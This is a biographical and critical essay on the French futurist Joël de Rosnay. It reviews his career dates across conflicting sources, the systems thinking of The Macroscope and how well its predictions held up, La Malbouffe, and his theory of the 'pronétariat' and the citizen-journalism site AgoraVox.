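# Joël de Rosnay: from molecular biology to French futurism

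## Career: the laboratory, MIT, the Institut Pasteur and the Cité des sciences

Joël de Rosnay is a French science writer and futurist who started out as a molecular biologist. Born in Curepipe, Mauritius, in 1937, he grew up in Paris and did research at the Institut Pasteur and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He then worked in diplomacy, venture capital, industrial applications and a science museum, in jobs that connected scientists with the people who use their results. The French public knows him mainly through his books, nearly twenty of them for general readers, including *Le Macroscope* (1975), an introduction to systems thinking. He also spent years explaining new technologies in the business magazine *L'Expansion* and on the radio station Europe 1. In 2005 he co-founded AgoraVox, a news site whose readers write the articles.

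*L'avenir de l'humanité réside dans l'intelligence collective augmentée*, Sylvie Logean's (2017) interview with de Rosnay for the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps*, introduces him as a *prospectiviste*. *Prospective* is the French name for the study of possible futures as a guide to present decisions, a sense the philosopher Gaston Berger gave the word in the 1950s. While a forecaster picks the most likely outcome, a prospectivist sets out several possible outcomes, works out what would lead to each, and asks which decisions today would favour one over another. In practice, the two are easily confused. Logean credits the 1975 book with having predicted today's technological revolutions, which is praise for a forecast, and de Rosnay himself translates the title of his museum post as "Director of Forecasting".

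The outline of de Rosnay's career is clear enough, but the sources conflict on the dates of his years at MIT, his arrival at the museum, and the founding of his consulting firm. Much of the record comes from de Rosnay himself. Crossroads to the Future's *Joël de Rosnay Resume*, a page of his personal website, mentions an honour of March 2018 and so dates from after that. The shorter biographical note accompanying his article *From Molecular Biology to Biotics* (de Rosnay, 2001) has nearly identical wording, so the two count as one source. Logean prints a separate chronology, and Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, adds a few career steps.

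| Post | Crossroads to the Future | Logean | Le Quotidien du Médecin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | no dates | 1969 to 1975 | no dates |
| Scientific attaché, French embassy in the United States | after MIT, no separate dates | not listed | not listed |
| European Enterprises Development | 1971 to 1975 | not listed | not listed |
| Director of research applications, Institut Pasteur | 1975 to 1985 | not listed | almost ten years |
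| Director at the Cité des sciences | until June 2002 | from 1982 | not listed |
| Biotics International | no founding date | founded 1992 | founded 1982 |
| Adviser to the prime minister of Mauritius | not listed | 2007 to 2014 | not listed |

### The first years at Pasteur, and the doctorate

Molecular biology studies life through the molecules inside cells, above all DNA, which stores hereditary information, RNA, which carries it, and proteins, which carry out most of the cell's functions. In his 2001 article, de Rosnay divided the history of biology into four periods. In the first, biologists described and classified species. In the second, molecular biologists explained the basic processes of the cell, first in bacteria and later in more complex cells. In the third, genetic engineering let biologists alter those processes. He thought genomics was opening a fourth period, in which people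 are both the experimenters and the subjects.

De Rosnay worked as a young researcher in molecular biology at the Institut Pasteur, a private research foundation in Paris, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, which does not name his laboratory or his research problem. Jacques Monod had joined the institute after the war and, from 1954, built up and directed its department of cellular biochemistry, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mort de Jacques Monod* recounts. In 1965 he shared the Nobel Prize in medicine with his Pasteur colleagues François Jacob and André Lwoff for work on how cells control their genes. *Monod as the founder of a new discipline* (2015) presents him as an experimenter and theorist who also built a discipline, and finds that his intellectual and institutional projects were closely linked.

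He calls himself *docteur ès sciences* (doctor of sciences). In the France of his youth, holders of the state doctorate in science used this title. The state doctorate was a higher research degree that often took many years of laboratory work. A 1984 reform replaced it with a single doctorate closer to the American PhD. The neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, a year older than de Rosnay, followed the usual path at Pasteur. According to the Collège de France's *Jean-Pierre Changeux*, he finished his bachelor's degree in 1957 and took his state doctorate under Monod in 1964.

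The subject, date and university of de Rosnay's doctorate are not on record. *Crossroads to the Future* gives only his doctoral title. Some biographical pages credit him with a doctorate from MIT, but he claims only a research post there, and the French title suggests a French degree. His reputation does not rest on his laboratory research in the 1960s, and his research papers are hard to trace. The résumé lists books and policy reports but no laboratory papers, though he may have published some, since popular authors often leave them out. The 2001 article appeared in a scientific journal, *Cellular and Molecular Biology*, but it surveys work from other people's laboratories, such as Robert Langer's drug-releasing implants at MIT.

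### MIT and the first molecular graphics

Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that de Rosnay left Pasteur for MIT on Monod's advice, to teach and do research where biology meets computing. *Crossroads to the Future* gives his subject as "biology and computer graphics" and his rank as research associate, normally a research appointment outside the professorial ranks. Casalegno, in *Une vision du futur*, calls him a former teacher at MIT, and Logean calls him *professeur*, which in French can mean any teacher. Research associate is the safest title, as it is the lowest of these and the one he uses himself.

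Computer graphics in biology was a young field that had begun at MIT. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists had built models of these shapes by hand. In 1964 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal heard from the director of Project MAC, MIT's large computing project, that a screen could show what looked like a solid object rotating. According to Macagno, Honig and Chasin's *Cyrus Levinthal* (2014), within three weeks he had learned enough programming to display a rotating alpha helix, a simple spiral found in many proteins. Over the next few years he and his colleagues wrote a set of programs known as Chemgraf. A user turned dials to twist the molecule and watched the new structure appear on the screen. Starting from that structure, the program then adjusted the angles of the chain to lower its energy,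 because a folded protein presumably has the lowest energy available to it.

The work also led to a famous puzzle. Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain trying shapes at random would need longer than the lifetime of the universe to find the right one. Since proteins do fold, he concluded that the sequence of amino acids must guide the chain along certain pathways.

It is uncertain whether de Rosnay belonged to this group. Neither Macagno and colleagues nor de Rosnay's résumé connects him with Levinthal, who left for Columbia University in 1968, a year before de Rosnay started, if Logean's date is right. The possible link is Monod, who had every reason to know what MIT was doing with computers. Levinthal had worked at Pasteur early in his career, in contact with the laboratories of Lwoff and Monod, and his second wife was a follower of Monod's. De Rosnay still valued the method in 2001,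 when he put computer graphics near the top of his list of recent advances, because a chemist can look at a complex molecule on the screen and test a change to it there before trying it in the laboratory.

Logean's closing date of 1975 is harder to accept. It would mean de Rosnay was still at MIT throughout his time in venture capital, and 1975 is also the year he returned to Pasteur. The newspaper most likely merged several jobs into one. The opening date could be correct, though it leaves barely two years for both MIT and the embassy before the investment job began in 1971. Read loosely, the résumé's dates of 1971 to 1975 could also include his time at the embassy.

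### Embassy, venture capital and the return to Pasteur

De Rosnay was scientific attaché at the French embassy in the United States, a job that involves following research and industry in the host country, reporting home on what matters, and connecting laboratories in the two countries. He then became scientific director of European Enterprises Development, a venture capital group, which buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow large. Crossroads to the Future does not describe his duties there, but a scientific director at such a firm usually judges whether the technology behind a proposal will work and whether anyone will want it.

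In 1975 de Rosnay returned to the Institut Pasteur as director of research applications, and he stayed until 1985. Jacques Monod, who had sent him to MIT, had run the institute since 1971 and remained in charge until his death on 31 May 1976. There is no record of whether Monod recruited him, but the timing makes it plausible.

The job was to get discoveries out of the laboratory and into use. Altier and Bourguinat (2008) give some idea of what this involves in their later description of Pasteur. In 2008 the institute had a department for business development and technology transfer that handled patents, inventions and agreements with industry. Since December 2000 it had also had an incubator for start-up companies. It took a share in each start-up, but sought its income mainly from selling them licences. The incubator opened fifteen years after de Rosnay's time there, and genetic engineering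 was only just becoming an industry in his day, so his own work must have differed in its details.

His 2001 article suggests that de Rosnay had found progress in this job slow. He complained that French laboratories communicated too little with one another, and that French drug companies had taken longer than American or British ones to trust combinatorial chemistry, a technique for making large numbers of molecules in parallel. He counted 1,100 biotechnology companies in Europe, up from 716 in 1996, but European biotechnology had brought only 50 new products to market in the previous sixteen years, roughly the time since he had left Pasteur. He put the cost of developing a single new molecule at about 3 billion francs.

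### Reports for governments

While handling industrial agreements at the Institut Pasteur, de Rosnay wrote "Biotechnologies and Bio-Industry", an annex on the possible future of that industry. It accompanied *Sciences de la vie et société*, a report on what the life sciences would mean for French society, which François Gros, François Jacob and the physician Pierre Royer delivered to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in 1979. Gros and Jacob were de Rosnay's colleagues at Pasteur, and Gros was its director from 1976 to 1981, according to the biographical sheet *François Gros*.

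A second report led in 1982 to the creation of CESTA, the Centre d'études des systèmes et des technologies avancées (Centre for the Study of Systems and Advanced Technologies). De Rosnay describes his role as "co-responsable" (jointly responsible), but Crossroads to the Future does not name the others involved. His own word is the only evidence for this role, though the claim is modest and the centre's name combines his two interests of those years.

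Logean lists de Rosnay as adviser on sustainable development to the prime minister of Mauritius, the country of his birth, from 2007 to 2014. De Rosnay's résumé oddly omits the post, though it mentions that the republic honoured him in 2018 for his contribution to research and the environment. The dates are plausible because Navin Ramgoolam, prime minister since 2005, lost office in December 2014, and a personal adviser would normally leave with him.

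### The Cité des sciences and Biotics International

The Cité des sciences et de l'industrie is a large public science museum at La Villette, in north-east Paris. De Rosnay was its director of forecasting and assessment until June 2002. Logean gives the French title as director of *prospective* and development, and Casalegno wrongly calls him director of the whole museum. His work covered forecasting where science and technology were heading, so that the museum could plan for it, and assessment ("évaluation" in French administrative language), which means checking how well an institution meets its aims.

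Logean dates the start of de Rosnay's job at the Cité to 1982, three years before de Rosnay, by his own account, left Pasteur and four years before the Cité opened in 1986. A museum of that size needs planners long before it opens, and he may have advised them. He is much less likely to have held a full directorship there while he was still a director at Pasteur, so 1985 or soon after is a better guess for the start.

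De Rosnay also founded Biotics International, which advises companies on how new technologies will affect their industries. *Le Quotidien du Médecin* dates its founding to 1982, but Logean, in *Le Temps*, gives 1992. He tells Logean that he coined *la biotique*, his word for the combination of biology and computing, in 1982. The simplest explanation is that *Le Quotidien du Médecin* confused the two dates, which favours 1992. However, a misprint in *Le Temps*, whose chronology is unreliable elsewhere, would explain the discrepancy just as well, and only the company's registration could settle it. On either date, he ran the private consultancy while he held a public post.

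After June 2002 he stayed on as adviser to the president of the Cité. Québec Science's *Demain le symbionet* (2011) identifies him in that role and describes the museum's mission as spreading scientific and technical culture, especially among the young. By then the Cité and an older Paris science museum, the Palais de la découverte, had merged into a public institution called Universcience. Logean met him in 2017 in his office at the Palais.

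### His posts in 2026

The latest dated evidence of his positions is from 2018. Crossroads to the Future, written after March of that year, when he was 80, describes him as president of Biotics International and special adviser to the president of the Cité. An undated notice from a Spanish research institute, CIB-CSIC's *Joël de Rosnay*, also names him as the firm's current president. The notice is unlikely to predate 2018, because it mentions his book *Epigenética*, probably the Spanish edition of the book on epigenetics he published in French that year.

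The advisory post is the more doubtful of the two, because he was adviser to a particular president and Universcience now has a new one. It has announced that Sylvie Retailleau, a physicist who was France's minister of higher education and research until September 2024, succeeds Bruno Maquart as president for a five-year term. Whether she kept de Rosnay as an adviser is unknown. His presidency of Biotics International does not depend on a minister or museum, and he may well still hold it, but no dated source confirms either post for 2026.

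## The Macroscope: systems thinking for the general reader

*Le Macroscope* was published in Paris in 1975, the year de Rosnay returned to the Pasteur Institute, and an English translation followed in New York in 1979. In *The Macroscope*, de Rosnay (1979) proposes a conceptual companion to the microscope and the telescope, for studying things too large, too slow and too complicated for the eye, such as a city or a national economy. His macroscope is a set of methods borrowed from several sciences, and he wrote the book to teach them to ordinary readers as well as to people in charge. He gives few definitions, preferring to repeat difficult ideas in new settings, and tells readers to start at whichever chapter they like.

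### One scheme for six systems

In the opening chapter, *Through the Macroscope*, de Rosnay compares nature and society to a nest of Russian dolls, with the planet as the largest doll and the cell as the smallest he examines. He looks for much the same things at each scale.

| System | What flows through it | Where it accumulates | What steadies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem | sunlight, carbon, nitrogen and other elements | air and sea, living matter, sediments | hunger, which trims species that grow too numerous |
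| Economy | goods and work one way, money the other | capital, savings, know-how | prices, banks, the state |
| City | people, food, fuel, water, information | warehouses, tanks, libraries | noise, high costs and insecurity, which drive people out |
| Firm | labour, money, energy, materials | stocks of goods, cash | managers who compare results with objectives |
| Body | food, oxygen, nerve signals, hormones | fat, sugar in the liver, calcium in bone | glands and brain |
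| Cell | glucose, oxygen, electrons | energy-storing molecules | enzymes, and the switches that control their production |

One of his clearest examples is calcium in the blood, which the body keeps between 8.5 and 10.5 milligrams per hundred millilitres. If the level drops too low, the parathyroid glands release a hormone that draws calcium out of the bones, slows its loss in urine and raises the amount the gut absorbs. If it rises too high, the thyroid releases another hormone, which sends calcium back into the bones.

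De Rosnay draws the market as a similar loop, in which rising demand lifts the price, firms produce more, and the price comes down again. But he then says that this loop cannot really work, because advertising, monopolies and investment made ahead of demand leave consumers with too little power. The two diagrams look alike, but only the first describes a working regulator, so the resemblance can suggest where to look for a regulator but cannot show that one exists. He finds a larger mismatch between ecology and economics, because the ecosystem runs on sunlight and recycles its materials, while the industrial economy burns a limited stock of fuel and throws its waste away.

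### Goals, flows and feedback

In "The Systemic Revolution", the second chapter of *The Macroscope*, de Rosnay defines a system as a set of elements "in dynamic interaction, organized for a goal". The word "goal" is hard to apply to a cell, because nobody chose its purpose the way engineers choose a washing machine's. De Rosnay answers that an observer infers the goal afterwards from the system's behaviour. A cell maintains its structure and copies itself, and "goal" is shorthand for that behaviour. Natural selection explains how such behaviour can arise without a designer, since cells that failed at it left no descendants.

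He extends the idea to the whole ecosystem, whose goal is supposedly to keep its balance and let life develop. He cites as evidence the oxygen in the air, which he believed had stayed at 21% for hundreds of millions of years. This step is much weaker because ecosystems do not reproduce as cells do, so selection cannot shape them toward a goal in the same way, and because geochemists now reconstruct large swings in oxygen over that period.

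An open system exchanges energy, matter and information with its surroundings. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape while wax and air pass through it. A closed system, in de Rosnay's usage, exchanges nothing and runs down until it can do no more work. Physicists usually call that an isolated system, and use "closed" for one that exchanges energy but no matter. Living things stay organised only because they are open, taking in usable energy and giving off heat and waste.

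Feedback occurs when the results of a process return to it as input. Negative feedback pushes against a change, as a thermostat does when it cuts the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback pushes in the same direction as the change, as when savings at compound interest grow faster and faster. It also works downwards, as when a debtor borrows to pay interest and then owes more interest. De Rosnay says that a positive loop left alone destroys its system, either by explosion or by bringing it to a standstill.

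The loops act on flows and reservoirs. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as a monthly wage, and a reservoir is an accumulated amount, such as a bank balance. In company accounts, the profit and loss statement shows a year of flows, and the balance sheet shows the reservoir levels on one day.

His account of nonlinear interaction is looser. He counts exponential growth as nonlinear because the amount added depends on the amount already there, but mathematicians would call growth at a fixed percentage linear, since twice as many people have twice as many births. His enzyme example is better. An enzyme works faster as it meets more of the molecules it transforms, but only until its active sites are full.

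### A tank, as an illustration

An invented example shows how a flow, a reservoir and a negative loop work together. A tank receives 10 litres of water a minute and loses 10% of its contents a minute. When it holds 50 litres, it loses only 5 a minute, so the level rises. At 150 litres it loses 15, so the level falls. It settles at 100 litres, where the loss equals the inflow. If someone raises the inflow to 12 litres a minute, it settles at 120. With an inflow of F litres a minute, the volume V changes at the rate F − 0.1V, which is zero when V = 10F. The volume moves halfway to its new level in about seven minutes, and half of the remaining distance in the next seven.

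Nobody set 100 litres as a target, and the tank has no mechanism for returning to it. The calcium loop, by contrast, would bring the calcium level back to its old range. To stay at 100 litres with an inflow of 12 litres a minute, the tank would need a float that opened the drain further, until it let out 12% of the water each minute.

A firm's stock of unsold goods resembles the tank, with production as the inflow and sales as the outflow. If the firm always sold a tenth of its stock each week, raising production by a fifth would eventually raise the stock by a fifth. But sales do not rise just because the warehouse is fuller. A manager has to notice the surplus and cut prices or production, and de Rosnay points out that the delay can do damage. When stocks run low and deliveries slow down, customers go to a competitor just as the extra production arrives, so the stock overshoots, which never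 happens in the simple tank.

In a population, deaths behave somewhat like the drain, because more people means more deaths. But births also increase with the population, so the inflow is not fixed. With births at 12% a year and deaths at 10%, the population grows by 2% a year, without settling at any level, until something such as a food shortage changes one of the rates. The analogy with water no longer holds when people change the rates on purpose or disagree about what the level should be.

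### The systemic approach and its rules

Analytic science takes a system apart and changes one variable at a time. According to de Rosnay, this works well when the parts are similar and affect one another weakly, like the molecules of a gas. His systemic approach focuses on the interactions between the parts. It changes several variables together, usually in a computer model, and follows the effects over time. He considers the two approaches complementary and calls his own table contrasting them a caricature.

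In that table, de Rosnay admits that systemic models are not rigorous enough to serve as a basis for knowledge, but are useful for decisions. To justify acting on such models, he borrows an argument from Dennis Meadows, the MIT researcher who led the study of limits to growth. Meadows argues that people who do without computer models rely on mental ones, which they piece together from fragments and intuition. This is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't show that the model is right. De Rosnay accepts this limit, warning that simulation shows tendencies and never an exact solution, and he asks users to keep correcting the model against reality.

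De Rosnay also distinguishes his approach from three related ones. It includes cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, but goes beyond it. General systems theory, associated with the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, seeks a mathematical description of all natural systems, whereas de Rosnay wants a method for organising knowledge and acting on it. He considers systems analysis, which identifies a system's parts and their connections, a necessary first step, but thinks that on its own it reduces the whole to its parts.

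De Rosnay draws from this "ten commandments" for anyone who has to act on a complex system. The first is to preserve variety. He relies on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a regulator needs as many kinds of response as the system has kinds of disturbance. A landscape reduced to grain, cattle and people has lost most of its ways of responding to disturbance, so farmers must replace them with pesticides. The principle is sound for regulators, but de Rosnay goes too far in treating variety as a general guarantee of stability. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May had shown mathematically that large systems with random connections tend to become less stable as they gain members and links.

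The second commandment is not to break a regulating loop for a quick result. Spraying insects also removes the birds that eat them, so the birds are missing when the insects return. Another is to find points where a small change has a large effect, and to act on several at once. De Rosnay's example is a simulation of solid waste by Jørgen Randers at MIT, in which no single measure was enough. The best result combined a 25% tax on extracting raw materials, a 25% subsidy for recycling, products that lasted 50% longer, twice the recyclable content and less raw material in each product.

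Several of the remaining rules are about managing people. De Rosnay advises leaders to set objectives and leave the daily details open, let those closest to a problem correct it, accept that change requires some disturbance from outside, and allow for the time a system takes to respond. He concedes that many readers will already know these things. The rules do not specify how much variety is enough or how long to wait, and a manager would need a model of the particular firm to work that out.

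He warns against drawing arrows between everything, which produces useless models, and against mistaking superficial resemblances for common laws. The worst danger, in his view, is a "unitary theory" that explains everything. He also concedes that biological models of society leave out force and conflict, and quotes the economist Jacques Attali's remark that molecules and microbes "will never complain of their condition". This objection also applies to his own book, whose first chapter acknowledges that struggles for power lie behind the economy's flows but sets them aside as beyond its scope.

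### MIT and the Group of Ten

De Rosnay, who had worked at MIT, organizes his history around the institute. In 1940 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were developing aiming devices for anti-aircraft guns. When they reduced the friction, the machinery began to swing out of control. Wiener asked the neurophysiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever behaved like that. Rosenblueth said that after certain injuries to the cerebellum, a patient lifting a glass of water makes larger and larger movements until the water spills. Wiener concluded that both the gun and the arm need a feedback loop that uses the effect of each movement to correct the next.

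The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who moved his team to MIT in 1952, applied ideas about nerves to machines and helped develop an artificial retina based on research on the frog's eye. The engineer Jay Forrester modeled factories, then cities, then the world. Meadows's team built on his world model for the limits-to-growth study, funded by the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. The diagrams of reservoirs and valves, the most visible part of de Rosnay's method, come from Forrester.

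The Group of Ten, a circle that met over dinner in Paris, also influenced de Rosnay. Chamak (2019), in *Science et politique*, traces it to the politician Robert Buron, the physician Jacques Robin, the biologist Henri Laborit and the sociologist Edgar Morin, who wanted political decisions to draw on science. The group first met in Robin's flat on 12 February 1969 and continued monthly until 1976. According to Vivien (2019), in *L'économie au prisme du Groupe des Dix*, de Rosnay joined in 1971 and Attali a year later.

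De Rosnay likes to compare these evenings with the Macy conferences, the American meetings of 1946 to 1953 where cybernetics took shape. Chamak thinks the comparison has limits. Both groups were interested in brains, behaviour and machines, but the Americans wanted a new science of mind and had no plan to advise politicians. She also finds that some French members mistook hypotheses for facts and applied ideas about cells to societies by analogy. Others objected at the time, including the writer David Rousset, who asked in February 1974 whether scientific concepts could work in politics at all. De Rosnay thanks the group for its criticism, and such exchanges probably influenced his warnings about analogy.

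One practical effect of the circle was the technology centre CESTA, which Attali proposed while he was an adviser to President Mitterrand. Chamak cites de Rosnay's report to the prime minister, dated 23 December 1981, on how to organise the centre. The report supports de Rosnay's claim that he helped found it.

### Did he foresee today's technology?

The case for de Rosnay as a prophet rests mainly on the fourth chapter, *Information and the Interactive Society*, where he imagines a "society in real time" in which information reaches people before they have to decide. A terminal at home combines television, telephone and teletype, and serves as library, shop, post office, classroom and theatre. Subscribers receive a newspaper tailored to their interests, consult doctors by video, manage their bank accounts and find people who share their tastes. All of this is now ordinary. He also thought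 that people could do practically all office work at home, and working from home became common only with the 2020 pandemic.

His warnings have held up even better. He wrote that a network that recorded what people asked for and liked could become a gigantic file on them, and companies have since built such files for advertising. He also feared that instant electronic participation would amplify gut reactions through positive feedback, to the point of "collective hysteria". He was thinking of polls and broadcasters, but outrage spreads on social media in much the same way.

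Much of this was reporting as well as foresight. The ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, already linked computers at thirty American universities, and companies were testing interactive cable television in Virginia and New Jersey. In *L'information et la société interactive* (2004), the French future studies journal *Futuribles* called the chapter "a remarkable foretaste of the Internet", but not really futurology, because its scenarios carry no dates and mostly extend American studies.

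De Rosnay's predictions for specific years were inaccurate. He expected 30 million American homes to have cable television in 1980, but fewer than 20 million did. In the first chapter, he predicted that 80% of humanity would live in cities of more than 100,000 people by 2000. By the United Nations' usual count, a little under half lived in towns and cities of any size that year. He also expected large cities to break up into village-like communities of home workers, which has not happened.

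The last chapter, *Scenario for a World*, describes an "ecosociety" through a reporter's travel notes. People talk to computers that act as intellectual assistants, and microbes make medicines and chemicals. Both predictions came true. De Rosnay's ecosociety also holds energy use at the level of the early 1980s and starts no new nuclear power stations. World energy use has roughly doubled since then, and France went on opening reactors. However, the scenario covers only developed countries, and a few of them, including Britain and Germany, now use less energy than in 1980, though without the communities of consumers that supervise industry in his ecosociety.

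Other parts, such as richer human relationships, a less material economy and a religious feeling that enriches all activities, are too vague to judge as right or wrong. The English text of this chapter is dated September 1978, when home computers were already on sale, so its mention of microcomputers is poor evidence of foresight in 1975. The communications chapter is safer evidence, because *Futuribles* found its main ideas in the French original.

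In a note to the fourth chapter, de Rosnay writes that his description of future services is "not a technological forecast", and he presents the ecosociety as one plausible future, not necessarily a probable one. This is *prospective* in its proper sense. Because he was not forecasting, his misses are excusable, but his hits also don't strictly count as successful predictions. He judged well which experiments of the early 1970s mattered, but misjudged how fast and on what equipment they would spread.

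### How new was it?

In June 1979, a reviewer for *Kirkus Reviews* objected that the "new world scientific system" in the English subtitle of *The Macroscope* was not new. The system drew on the Group of Ten and on a modified version of the Club of Rome's limits to growth. The reviewer also found the book's surveys of each field often too elementary, and wondered how anyone would get from the present to the ideal ecosystem.

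De Rosnay had already conceded most of the point about novelty in the book. He says that the systemic approach is not a new concept, but that the integration of disciplines around it is new. The French subtitle describes only a move "towards a global vision". In his notes, de Rosnay also credits two earlier users of the word "macroscope", the novelist Piers Anthony and the ecologist Howard Odum. His claim that the integration was new holds for the teaching, since few books used one set of diagrams to explain everything from blood calcium to inflation to a general reader. It is weaker for research, because Wiener's and Forrester's circles had been working across the same disciplines for decades. The reviewer's question about how to reach the ecosociety remains unanswered, because the travel notes begin after the change has happened.

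The Club of Rome's influence was also less direct than the review suggests. Vivien recounts that when the Group of Ten met the Club in November 1972, Robin came away thinking that its leaders took the market economy for granted and saw world problems too technocratically. De Rosnay's ecosociety keeps private enterprise but puts it under the control of consumers, and Vivien thinks de Rosnay was probably one of the first to use the word "ecosocialism". De Rosnay and the economist René Passet, another member of the group, wanted to rebuild economics on the life sciences and looked forward to a "bioeconomy", but Vivien shows that they meant quite different things by the word. Vivien believes their disagreement can still clarify today's arguments over the industrial use of plant matter, which is also called a "bioeconomy".

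The English edition went out of print but found new readers online, where the systems researcher Francis Heylighen and a colleague posted a scan of the whole book, including the drawings, for anyone to read. On the Principia Cybernetica web page *"The Macroscope", a book on the systems approach*, created in 1997, Heylighen recommends it as an easy introduction to cybernetics and systems thinking. De Rosnay was an associate of the project, so the praise is not disinterested.

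## Popular science books and citizen journalism

De Rosnay wrote his first book, *Les Origines de la vie* (1966), for the general public nine years before *Le Macroscope*. It traced the path from the atom to the living cell. He also wrote for *L'Expansion* and spoke on Europe 1, and several of his later co-authors were journalists. Jean-Louis Servan-Schreiber, who co-founded *L'Expansion*, joined him for *Une vie en plus* (2005), about what people should do with longer lives. Dominique Simonnet, a journalist at the news magazine *L'Express*, worked on that book and on *La plus belle histoire du monde*.

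### *La Malbouffe*

In 1979 de Rosnay and his wife Stella published *La Malbouffe*, a guide to eating well to live better. *Bouffe* is slang for food and *mal* means badly, so the title roughly means "junk food". According to a short Humboldt University glossary entry, *La malbouffe*, they meant food that fails to meet the body's needs because it is too fatty, too sugary or short of nutrients. This is a biologist's definition, and it leaves eaters to solve the problem by buying and cooking something else.

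Later research broadly supports the warning but suggests that the definition was incomplete. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health gave 20 adults two weeks of ultra-processed meals and two weeks of unprocessed meals. Both menus offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed menu.

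Humboldt University credits the de Rosnays with inventing the word *malbouffe*. They have a good claim to it, but Sciences Humaines (2013) notes only that it was already a book title in 1979, which doesn't rule out earlier uses. The word became famous twenty years later, largely through José Bové, a sheep farmer and activist. In August 1999 he and other farmers dismantled a half-built McDonald's in Millau, in southern France, and he made *malbouffe* a slogan against industrial farming and global trade. People now use the word for the way companies produce and sell food, as well as for what is in it.

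### One story from the universe to humans

In *La plus belle histoire du monde* (1996), Simonnet interviews three scientists. The astrophysicist Hubert Reeves covers the universe up to the formation of the Earth. De Rosnay then discusses the origin and evolution of life, and the palaeontologist Yves Coppens, one of the discoverers of the fossil Lucy, discusses humans. They present this history as a single process in which particles combine into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into cells and cells into organisms, and which continues in human culture.

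De Rosnay's part returns to the subject of his 1966 book. In his account, simple gases around the young Earth formed larger molecules, which collected in shallow water. Some of these molecules formed droplets that held their contents together while exchanging material with the outside. Droplets that lasted and multiplied crowded out the others, so a kind of selection occurred before genes existed.

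Chemists have confirmed parts of this. In 1953 Stanley Miller passed sparks through water vapour and a mixture of such gases, and obtained amino acids. But nobody has shown the whole route from amino acids to a cell that copies itself, and many geologists now doubt that the early atmosphere held as much methane and ammonia as Miller assumed. Natural selection also has no direction towards human beings, although the single story is easy to read that way. Bacteria have stayed single-celled for more than three billion years and still far outnumber animals.

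### The pronétariat against the owners of the media

De Rosnay and Revelli (2006) argue in *La révolte du pronétariat* that the class struggle of the information age is between those who own the media and those who once only read and watched. The owners, whom they call "infocapitalists", are the television channels, publishers and record companies that hold the copyrights and control how content reaches people. The *pronétariat*, a word that combines *prolétariat* with "net", consists of ordinary internet users who produce and share content.

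De Rosnay and Revelli's argument starts from the cost of copying. A newspaper owner needed presses and lorries, and a broadcaster needed one of a limited number of frequencies, so a few firms could decide what everyone saw. A digital copy costs almost nothing, and anyone can send it anywhere. Amateurs also have tools close to those of professionals, and can link their sites together without going through a post office or telephone exchange. Owners therefore lose the power that depended on scarcity, unless they can restore that scarcity. De Rosnay and Revelli think record companies were trying to do this when they sued people for sharing music.

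They also thought the public was ready to leave. In American surveys, the share of people who trusted what they read in newspapers fell from 80% to 59% in about twenty years. Their sales figures are muddled. They report that the number of people buying a daily paper worldwide rose from 374 million in 1999 to 395 million, but on the next page they say that paid sales were falling by 2% a year. They also attribute the slogan they parody, "Proletarians of all countries, unite", to Karl Liebknecht in 1915, but Marx and Engels had put it at the end of the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848.

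De Rosnay reached much of his own audience through the infocapitalists. The book lists *L'Expansion* among the titles that the industrialist Serge Dassault had bought, and it lists Hachette, the group that owned the book's publisher, Fayard. The book's claims about the revolt are also less certain than its title suggests. The introduction describes the new media as gradually replacing television and the press, but the chapter on journalism describes them as a complement.

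Many of de Rosnay and Revelli's predictions came true. They expected people to watch programmes when and where they liked, software to recommend what to watch, and advertisers to move from television to targeted advertising online. They also expected "infomediaries", who are neither journalists nor people in power, to shape public opinion, as influencers now do. They hoped users would produce much of the content, as now happens, but they did not foresee how soon a few companies would control how it circulates. They welcomed Google's advertising because it let amateurs earn money from their sites, but Google also influenced which sites people found. Facebook and YouTube soon gained similar influence over which amateurs reached an audience.

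### AgoraVox as a test

Revelli and de Rosnay launched AgoraVox in March 2005. It was the first French site of its kind, according to *Journalisme participatif et citoyen sur Internet* (2009). Revelli seems to have done more of the practical work. He had founded the company behind the site, Cybion, which tracked online information for business clients. The professors who examined his doctoral thesis credit AgoraVox to him and his team in their report, *Rapport de soutenance de Monsieur Carlo Revelli* (2007).

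AgoraVox was modelled on OhmyNews, a South Korean site founded in 2000. According to de Rosnay and Revelli, some 40,000 citizen reporters supplied 80% of OhmyNews's content, and about 40 journalists wrote the rest and checked everything. The site received around 200 contributions a day and rejected fewer than 30% of them. AgoraVox was just as open to contributors but relied on volunteers for much of the checking.

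Software sorted each article by keywords into a section such as politics or science and sent it to moderators who knew the subject. The moderators were contributors whom the site had promoted for the number and quality of their articles. They voted without seeing who else had voted or how, and an article needed a certain number of votes to appear. Cybion's staff helped verify information, and the editors promised to delete any article that proved inaccurate.

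Hiding the votes was a good precaution because it kept moderators from following one another. The rule for promoting writers to moderator, which from December 2007 required only four published articles, is more doubtful. De Rosnay and Revelli describe a virtuous circle in which people whose articles fit the site's editorial approach become moderators and then approve more articles that fit it. This keeps the site consistent but does nothing to correct a mistake that most moderators share.

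AgoraVox had 1,000 registered writers within eight months and nearly 40,000 by 2009, though many people who register on such sites never write anything. According to International Journalism Festival's *agoravox at the festival*, which publicized the site's panels at a 2011 conference, AgoraVox had over a million users and ranked second among French news sites, behind *Le Figaro*. A million users a month is plausible, since Google's estimates that year came to about 50,000 visitors a day, but the ranking is not, because *Le Monde* alone drew several times as many.

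Professional journalists complained that blogs lacked proper checks. De Rosnay and Revelli partly agreed, writing that a site like theirs increases the risk of rumour, disinformation and manipulation, and therefore needs editors. They also quoted the American judge Richard Posner, who thought blogs had more safeguards than newspapers, but of a different kind.

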